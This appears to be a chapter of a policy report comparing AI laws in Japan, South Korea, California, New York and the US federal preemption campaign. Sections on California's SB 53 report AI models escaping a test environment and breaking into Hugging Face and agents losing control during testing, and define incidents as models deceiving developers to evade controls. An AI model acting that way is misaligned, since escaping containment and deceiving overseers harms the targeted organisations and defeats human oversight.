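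This argument is partly about growth, since British firms and public services need the models for the growth plan to work, and partly about security, since the institute needs them for its tests. It has some force because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted a code tied to binding rules, so a company could leave Britain more easily. But the institute lost access for 17 days in the autumn, when Britain had no such law, so not legislating does not guarantee access either. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for any AI sold in Britain.

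Dependence on American companies and the American government did more to delay the law than growth arguments did, contrary to what critics of the competitiveness frame might expect. Clifford's plan recommended clarifying frontier rules quickly, and the MPs who want a law now argue that it would help growth. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to ministers' wish to stay close to the Trump administration. An agreement through the G20 would face the same difficulty, because the United States is a member and has so far signed only the summit declarations that placed few demands on its companies.

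## AI promotion laws in Japan and South Korea

Unlike Britain, Japan and South Korea have put their AI growth policies into law. Japan's parliament passed a promotion law in May 2025 that contains no penalties. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act five months earlier, and that law combines industrial policy with binding duties on companies. The two laws are a good test of whether safety rules last longer in a statute meant mainly to promote the industry.

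### Japan's promotion act

In early 2024 the Japanese government was signalling a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The bill it brought to parliament a year later was very different. In its outline of the law, the Cabinet Office said that Japan was lagging behind in developing and using AI, and that many citizens were worried about the technology. The upper house passed the bill on 28 May 2025, and the act was fully in force by September.

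Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the official English version, has 28 articles. Article 3 sets the aims of keeping research and development ability in Japan and increasing the "international competitiveness" of its AI industries. It also describes AI as important for national security. One paragraph covers harm, with crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. The translation does not contain the word "safety".

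Most of the act tells the government what to do. These are the provisions that matter most for companies:

- **Cooperation.** Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. The same article asks them to try to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI.
- **Guidelines.** Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms.
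- **Investigation and guidance.** Article 16 tells the government to analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then to give guidance or advice, or take "other necessary measures".
- **Headquarters.** Articles 19 to 28 set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and to which every other minister belongs. It drafts a basic plan for the cabinet to approve.

Japan's act sets no fine for companies that ignore the guidance and gives officials no power to order them to stop. Article 16 also doesn't let officials demand documents or enter premises, powers the EU's AI Office now has. The duty to cooperate therefore depends mainly on companies' concern for their reputation and their wish to stay on good terms with ministries. Japan's existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says foreign companies doing AI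 business in the country should expect the act to cover them too.

The government has used its planning powers quickly. In December 2025 the headquarters adopted the guidelines, and the cabinet approved the first basic plan. One of the plan's three principles is to promote innovation while reducing risks. Its four policies are to speed up the use of AI, strengthen Japan's ability to develop it, make it more trustworthy, and prepare society to work alongside it. Although trustworthiness is one of its goals, the plan imposes no duties on developers.

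The Grok scandal in January 2026 showed how Japan's approach works against a foreign company. The Cabinet Office asked X, the social network where people were using the chatbot, to prevent it from making sexualised images of real people. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved. The EU responded to the scandal with a ban and fines. Japan's promotion act allowed officials only to make a request, and they would have needed another law to force a change.

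Japan's AI promotion act has lasted through one change of prime minister, from Shigeru Ishiba, whose government proposed it, to Sanae Takaichi, whose government wrote the first plan under it. This was a mild test of its durability because both leaders came from the Liberal Democratic Party. The cabinet can rewrite the plan at any time. The act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends, but sets no date for the review.

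### What the Korean act promotes

The stated purposes of South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET's English translation, 2025) are protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and "strengthening national competitiveness". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, calls the act the first statute to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory framework.

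South Korea's act, as amended in January 2026, has 17 articles in its chapter on technology and industry and ten in its chapter on ethics and trust (KLRI, 2026). The technology and industry chapter covers training data, support for small firms and start-ups, overseas expansion, data centres, regional clusters of AI companies, and help with the cost of buying AI products.

The act also gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, in Article 12. The American testing centre still lacks one.

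### The duties and how the ministry narrowed them

The Korean act regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. The list resembles the EU's high-risk tier, although the Korean act bans no practices outright. A business that provides such a system must have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as is technically feasible, measures to protect users, human oversight, and records of these measures.

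*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, then narrowed these duties without asking the Assembly to amend the act. Sangchul Park is a law professor who has argued against an EU-style law since 2021 and serves on the presidential AI council. His account of the ministry's motives therefore comes from a critic, but his points about the texts are easy to check.

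The ministry's guideline counts hiring software as high-impact only if the hiring is fully automated. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter who makes the final choice, like the German product in the EU example, would probably not count as high-impact. The ministry said that few existing uses other than highly automated self-driving cars would be high-impact. Its decree then exempted self-driving cars from some or all of the duties if they comply with the transport rules.

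The ministry also changed who is protected. Suppose someone applies for a job at a company that uses hiring software developed by one firm and resold by another. The EU's act gives both the developer and the hiring company duties that protect the applicant. The Korean act protects "users", which the ministry reads to include the hiring company. So the developer and the reseller must protect the employer, which could have protected itself by contract, while the main duties give the applicant no direct protection. The guidelines recommend taking people like the applicant into account, but Park thinks this only adds to the confusion.

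The act requires providers only to "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effect on basic rights, and there is no penalty for skipping the assessment. But public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, so checking for harm gives a supplier a competitive advantage in public contracts. This could work well for companies that sell to government, but it gives others little reason to do the assessment.

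The labelling rules affect more companies. Providers must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must mark generated output. A logo in the interface is enough while the content stays inside the service. When a user downloads an image, the file needs either a visible mark or a machine-readable mark plus at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic deepfakes need a mark that people can see or hear. The act doesn't apply to ordinary people who use these tools, although they make most deepfakes. Anyone can also crop a logo out of a picture.

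### A developer above the threshold

Article 32 covers the most capable models and is closest to the safety frame. It drew on the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, and partly on a California bill that the governor had vetoed. It applies to a system that was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses risks that could broadly and seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The training threshold is the same as the interim one in Biden's 2023 order.

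Suppose an American developer with no office in South Korea trains a model on 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Together the chips perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, so they pass the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than 12 days. The developer trains for 35 days and reaches about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The model also meets the other two conditions, launches in South Korea in spring 2027 and has two million users there.

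1. **Risk management.** The developer must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and run a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents.
2. **Reports.** It must send the results to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* gives the deadlines in the draft notice. The first report is due three months after confirmation that the rules apply, and later ones every year. If that confirmation comes on 1 April, the developer has until 1 July. It must report a significant change or new risk within a month, and a serious incident within seven days.
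3. **Local representative.** It must appoint a representative in South Korea, because it averages more than a million users there. Large sales or an earlier fine under the act would also trigger this duty.
4. **Enforcement.** If it sends no report, the ministry can investigate and order it to comply. If it ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000.

Foreign companies with worldwide sales of one trillion won need a representative regardless of how many users they have. The maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of that figure, which a large company would hardly notice. The ministry's order matters more, because a developer that openly defied it would risk its Korean customers and its reputation.

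The article doesn't require government testing before release or set a limit on acceptable risk. But it does require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, which the White House Accord does not.

It is unclear how many models Article 32 covers. Asia Business Daily reported that in September 2025 the government said no model anywhere met the computing standard. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above it, though he calls such figures speculative. He also argues that the computing used in training is becoming a worse guide to ability, because models now gain a lot from the computing they use while answering. One of the world's most capable models could therefore fall below the standard.

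### Cross-party votes and pressure to postpone

The ministry first tried to pass an AI law in South Korea's 2020–2024 National Assembly. Its bill included the principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them later. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill lapsed. The next Assembly dropped the principle and merged 19 bills into one. The science committee approved the merged bill unanimously in November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

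Days later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, setting off a political crisis. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the AI act on 26 December. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, calls the bipartisan support for the act overwhelming, and Seoulz (2026) counts 260 votes in favour, out of 300 seats. Legislators knew the text had faults, and the chair of the judiciary committee argued for passing it first and amending it later.

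Park reports that ministry officials privately described the duties as a concession made to get the promotion chapters passed. The officials mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry, and they needed the votes of progressive legislators and the consent of activist groups. In South Korea, safety rules thus helped growth policy pass, the reverse of what advocates of the competitiveness frame usually expect.

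Lee Jae-myung, whose party had been in opposition under Yoon, won the presidency in June 2025. He wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and he kept the act. Based on Lewis's research on American agencies, such a change of party would be expected to raise the risk of repeal, but Lee's party held the most seats in the Assembly that passed the act, so he had no reason to treat it as his opponent's law.

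Industry and some members of the Democratic Party pushed to postpone South Korea's AI Basic Act. In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, one of the few former scientists on the science committee, introduced a bill to delay enforcement for three years. The committee did not support the bill, and the Human Rights Commission urged caution about any delay. The presidential council also considered a deferral but decided against it, partly because it would have needed the National Assembly's agreement.

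Companies had more success with the detailed rules. A Korean start-up group said many young firms were unprepared. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, wanted the decree to shift responsibility to any business that substantially modified a general-purpose system for a high-impact use. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry not to require outside certification. Park writes that the government considered American companies' views carefully because of the alliance with Washington and possible trade disputes.

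The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports criticism of the draft decree from both civil society and industry by November 2025. Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would hold back Korean competitiveness. The groups objected to how few systems the decree covered, but a small company still has to work out whether its own systems are covered.

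### The first year in force

The act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT had promised not to fine companies for at least a year and to support them instead. It also limited investigations to serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. The EU needed a new regulation to delay its high-risk duties, but the Korean ministry could suspend most enforcement, and extend the suspension, by announcement.

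Companies have spent the year asking what the rules mean, and by late September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about labelling and transparency (조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Confusion also continued over what counts as high-impact. But Amazon's cloud business praised the emphasis on guidance over punishment as a reference for other countries (심 (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

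The amendments passed so far mostly promote AI or widen access to it. The first, which the Assembly approved on 31 December 2025, renamed the presidential council and created a legal basis for AI research institutes, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Provisions that took effect in July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and they also support people who have difficulty using AI (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). In October, another amendment made it compulsory to share training data built with government money (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026).

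*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine amendment bills that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Some would tighten the safety rules. A conservative member wants the state to designate and manage models that threaten national security, and a member of the ruling party wants companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Another bill would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages staff. Others would relax the rules, for instance by exempting simple photo editing from labelling requirements. In early August, seven of the nine bills were in committee and the other two were open for public comment.

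Business pressure continued in October, when the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers (박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). But on 6 November the government moved to give the act a more central role. It adopted a framework under which ministries should rely first on the act and other existing laws, and write separate AI laws only for gaps such as defence (서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026)). The government said it wanted to avoid overlapping rules and make regulation predictable for business, so in this case the competitiveness frame protected the act.

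### Whether promotion laws protect binding duties

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | May 2025 | December 2024 |
| Fully in force | September 2025 | January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |
| Main duty on companies | Cooperate with government measures | Notices and labels; safeguards for high-impact AI; risk management and reports for the largest models |
| Maximum fine | None | 30 million won |
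| Responsible body | Headquarters under the prime minister | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Political test | New prime minister from the same party | New president from the other main party |

Japan's law is likely to last because almost nobody has a reason to oppose it, so we can infer little about safety from its survival. If officials decide that developers must report accidents, they will have to persuade parliament to pass another law. The current law only provides a forum where they can propose one.

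The Korean duties have survived better in law than in practice. The Assembly has not repealed any of them, despite an impeachment, a change of ruling party and a campaign for delay. But the ministry has read the high-impact duties so narrowly that they apply to very few products. It left the duties on the largest models much as the Assembly wrote them, which was easy because no Korean model had reached the computing threshold. The EU probably left its equivalent rules alone for a similar reason.

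Enforcement is weak partly because the same ministry promotes and polices the industry. A minister who wants South Korea to be among the top three AI powers has little to gain from fining a Korean start-up over a missing label.

Binding duties in the statute are still useful even when a ministry neglects them. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks the plain meaning of the act covers companies that use AI in their business, such as the employer in the hiring example. A judge could agree with him, or a later minister could withdraw the guideline, without a vote in the Assembly. The presidential council has also told the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect "affected persons", such as the job applicant, instead of users, such as the employer, while easing other burdens.

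The ministry can start to impose fines on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, unless it extends the grace period.

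## California's two frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

South Korea's duties on the largest AI models drew partly on SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which covers the same kind of model but asks much less of developers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, and the advocacy group Economic Security California Action sponsored both. The governor and the legislature's majority party stayed the same, so a change of party can't explain the different outcomes, as it might for Executive Order 14110. But the public case for the bill changed along with the duties in it, so their effects on the outcome are hard to separate.

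### The duties and arguments in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. The duties followed the life of a model:

1. **Before training**, the developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely.
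2. **Before release**, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. **Every year**, it had to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance.
4. **After a safety incident**, it had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general.

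If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models and begun work on CalCompute, a public cloud computing service for researchers.

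Supporters argued mainly from safety. Wiener worried about AI helping people shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and told KQED, a public broadcaster, "It's not science fiction at all." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction.

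Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 over concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Critics also called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, since developers can't switch off other people's copies of published weights. That objection was much weaker by the end, because the final bill's shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. Developers of open models had better reason to worry about liability for what others did with a lightly modified copy.

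### Newsom's veto and the expert working group

The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens with a point about competitiveness, that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He argued that it would have applied strict rules to basic functions of large models, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that the public could get a "false sense of security", though he accepted the need for safety protocols. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener.

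Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose an approach. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which presents California as the centre of global AI innovation and recommends a policy of "trust but verify". Companies would disclose how they manage risks, and the state would give outsiders ways to check, such as independent evaluation, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The report also found that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its March draft.

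*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind this policy. Regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Mandatory disclosure is meant to ease this dilemma by giving legislators better evidence for the next law.

### SB 53's duties and thresholds

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had added the working group's approach to SB 53. Newsom signed a narrower version that September. The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

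- **Safety frameworks.** A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.
- **Reports on new models.** When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part.
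- **Internal use.** It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from models it uses inside the company.
- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish staff responsible for managing severe risks who report dangers.
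- **Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 also revived CalCompute. If the legislature provides the money, a state consortium must propose a framework for CalCompute by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the register entry for the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed no report.

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, and a court could have decided what counted as reasonable. Under SB 53, the developer applies the standard in its own framework. If the framework allows release with certain safeguards, the developer can add them, publish its assessment and release the model.

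| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, in force 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, with an edited version made public | Public framework that the developer must follow | Survived |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Published risk assessment | Became disclosure |
| Independent audit | Every year | Statement on the role of outside evaluators | Became disclosure |
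| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Nothing | Disappeared |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Survived, weaker |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and many contractors | Staff responsible for severe risks | Survived, narrower |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | Survived, much smaller |
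| Large cloud customers | Providers must check who they are | Nothing | Disappeared |
| State oversight | New board | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Board disappeared |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Survived |

Several of these losses came late. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of employees SB 53 protects. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

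### Whether the argument or the lighter duties mattered more

The competitiveness frame was more prominent in 2025. The Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a way to boost innovation as well as protect the public.

But the change of argument was smaller than that title suggests. SB 1047 also had "innovation" in its full name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Newsom vetoed it even though it contained the same computing programme, the most direct economic benefit in either bill. Much of the case for SB 53 was about transparency, which fits the safety frame at least as well as the competitiveness frame.

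Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 either. He objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and then concentrates on the richest companies. SB 53 did drop the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest: the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the large penalties.

The lighter duties are therefore the better explanation. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises the law for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and approval before release. The new argument also did not protect SB 53 from further cuts. Wiener's July version included future independent audits, but these were gone by September, when the public case for the bill had already changed.

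The legislature readily supported both bills. The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 for the milder SB 53. Because the votes came at different stages, they don't show that senators preferred the stricter bill, but they suggest that the obstacle to SB 1047 was the governor.

SB 53's new argument probably still helped persuade Newsom. An expert report he had commissioned, partly from a critic of SB 1047, made it easier for him to sign SB 53. By then, Republicans in Washington were also trying to override state AI laws, and Newsom could present California as the alternative. A bill with SB 53's argument and SB 1047's duties would be a cleaner test of the argument's effect, but no such bill reached him.

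### The first year of SB 53

Companies have published frameworks under the law. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking this promise. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy that doesn't cover loss of control. The company says it is confident that it complies, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

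Whatever a court would decide, outsiders could make this accusation only because SB 53 turned a company's own policy into a legal commitment, so disclosure has had some effect. However, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, points out that companies write the rules themselves. A developer that promises less is less likely to break the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the state would have no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

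SB 53's incident reporting rules failed their first big test. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily.

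SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill.

It is unclear how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

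In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was the first major developer to request changes to it. OpenAI proposed limiting the definition of an incident to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request supports the idea that companies come to defend rules they already follow. OpenAI had also just suffered an embarrassing failure and would benefit if its rivals had to report theirs.

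No penalty under SB 53 had come to light by early December. Attorney General Rob Bonta instead used older laws against OpenAI. He served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*) and sued it on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

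*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order would cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. SB 53 may still be useful in such cases because it makes companies put their safety promises in writing, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises were deceptive.

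### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still before California's. It was closer to SB 1047 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's new law. The amendments removed the release ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and added an oversight office within its financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

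So neither state's final law kept the release ban or the largest penalties. New York's amendments also support the lighter-duties explanation, but they are not independent evidence, because Hochul modeled them on SB 53. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. SB 53 has spread in a way the vetoed SB 1047 could not have, and the duties it has spread are weaker than SB 1047's.

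### The dropped duties return

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. It also required agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

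The resulting proposals, published on 18 November, go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for:

- baseline standards that the state sets and all AI companies must follow;
- compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- wider incident reporting;
- state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
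- state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, whereas the new proposal would let the state order a shutdown. Nick Maduros, whose agency wrote the report, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin", but the governor's case rested mainly on recent incidents and the danger of catastrophe. Safety arguments had not persuaded Newsom to accept these duties in 2024, when such incidents were still hypothetical.

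The proposals are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he won't have to sign or defend them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, is also a Democrat and has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra will face the same industry that defeated the duties in 2024, although OpenAI now wants at least part of the law strengthened.

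## The campaign to override state AI laws, and the 2026 elections

Newsom's November proposals can bind AI developers only if Congress leaves room for them, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law by setting a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, which states may raise but not lower. The campaign against state AI laws wants Congress to set a ceiling instead, as it did when it deregulated airlines and barred states from controlling fares and routes.

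The argument for a federal ceiling on state AI laws is about competitiveness. Supporters say a developer that must follow fifty different rulebooks will spend more on lawyers and release products later than a Chinese rival with one. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

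The "patchwork" of state AI laws puts fewer duties on AI companies than the slogan suggests. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) counts thousands of state AI bills and hundreds of state AI laws, but most of the laws put no duties on AI companies; some, for example, set up study committees or school guidelines. The fight is over the few laws that do impose duties, such as California's SB 53, and over those that states might pass next.

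### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that kept regulating AI would risk losing funds. Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, briefly agreed to a five-year version with exemptions and then withdrew her support. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed.

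Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, used several kinds of pressure:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that a law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of state laws it considered onerous, and states on it could lose some broadband money.
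- Two federal regulators, for communications and for trade, would consider whether their existing powers could displace state rules.
- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress. The draft was not to override state laws on child safety, data centre construction or a state's own use of AI.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with an existing federal law. A conflict with the president's policy isn't enough. SB 53 was still in force a year after the order.

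The White House sent Congress its recommendations, the National Policy Framework, in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. States would keep their general powers to protect children and prevent fraud. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, thought that even with all three branches of the federal government involved, preemption would require a bipartisan compromise. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

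### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

The compromise came from the House, where Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Mitchell (2026) described it as an answer to the White House's call in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Obernolte had tried for months to get a Democrat to sign on, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

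DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that policy for such a transformative technology "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

The full text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) runs to 269 pages and also covers jobs, cybersecurity and research, but the bargain is in its first title. The section that overrides state law justifies doing so with a finding that AI development is "a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness". The sections that put duties on developers focus on catastrophic risk, which the draft defines almost as SB 53 does. Each framing is therefore attached to the provisions its supporters wanted.

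| Subject | What supporters of preemption gain | What supporters of safety rules gain |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | No state may specifically regulate the development of any AI model | States keep general laws, lawsuits under common law, and rules on products after release |
| Testing centre | Information that companies share stays confidential | A statute, and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 |
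| Safety frameworks | One federal duty, only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue | A public framework that the developer must follow, including for models it uses internally |
| Audits | Private auditors, whose reports are exempt from public records law | Licensed auditors who judge whether the safeguards are adequate, twice a year |
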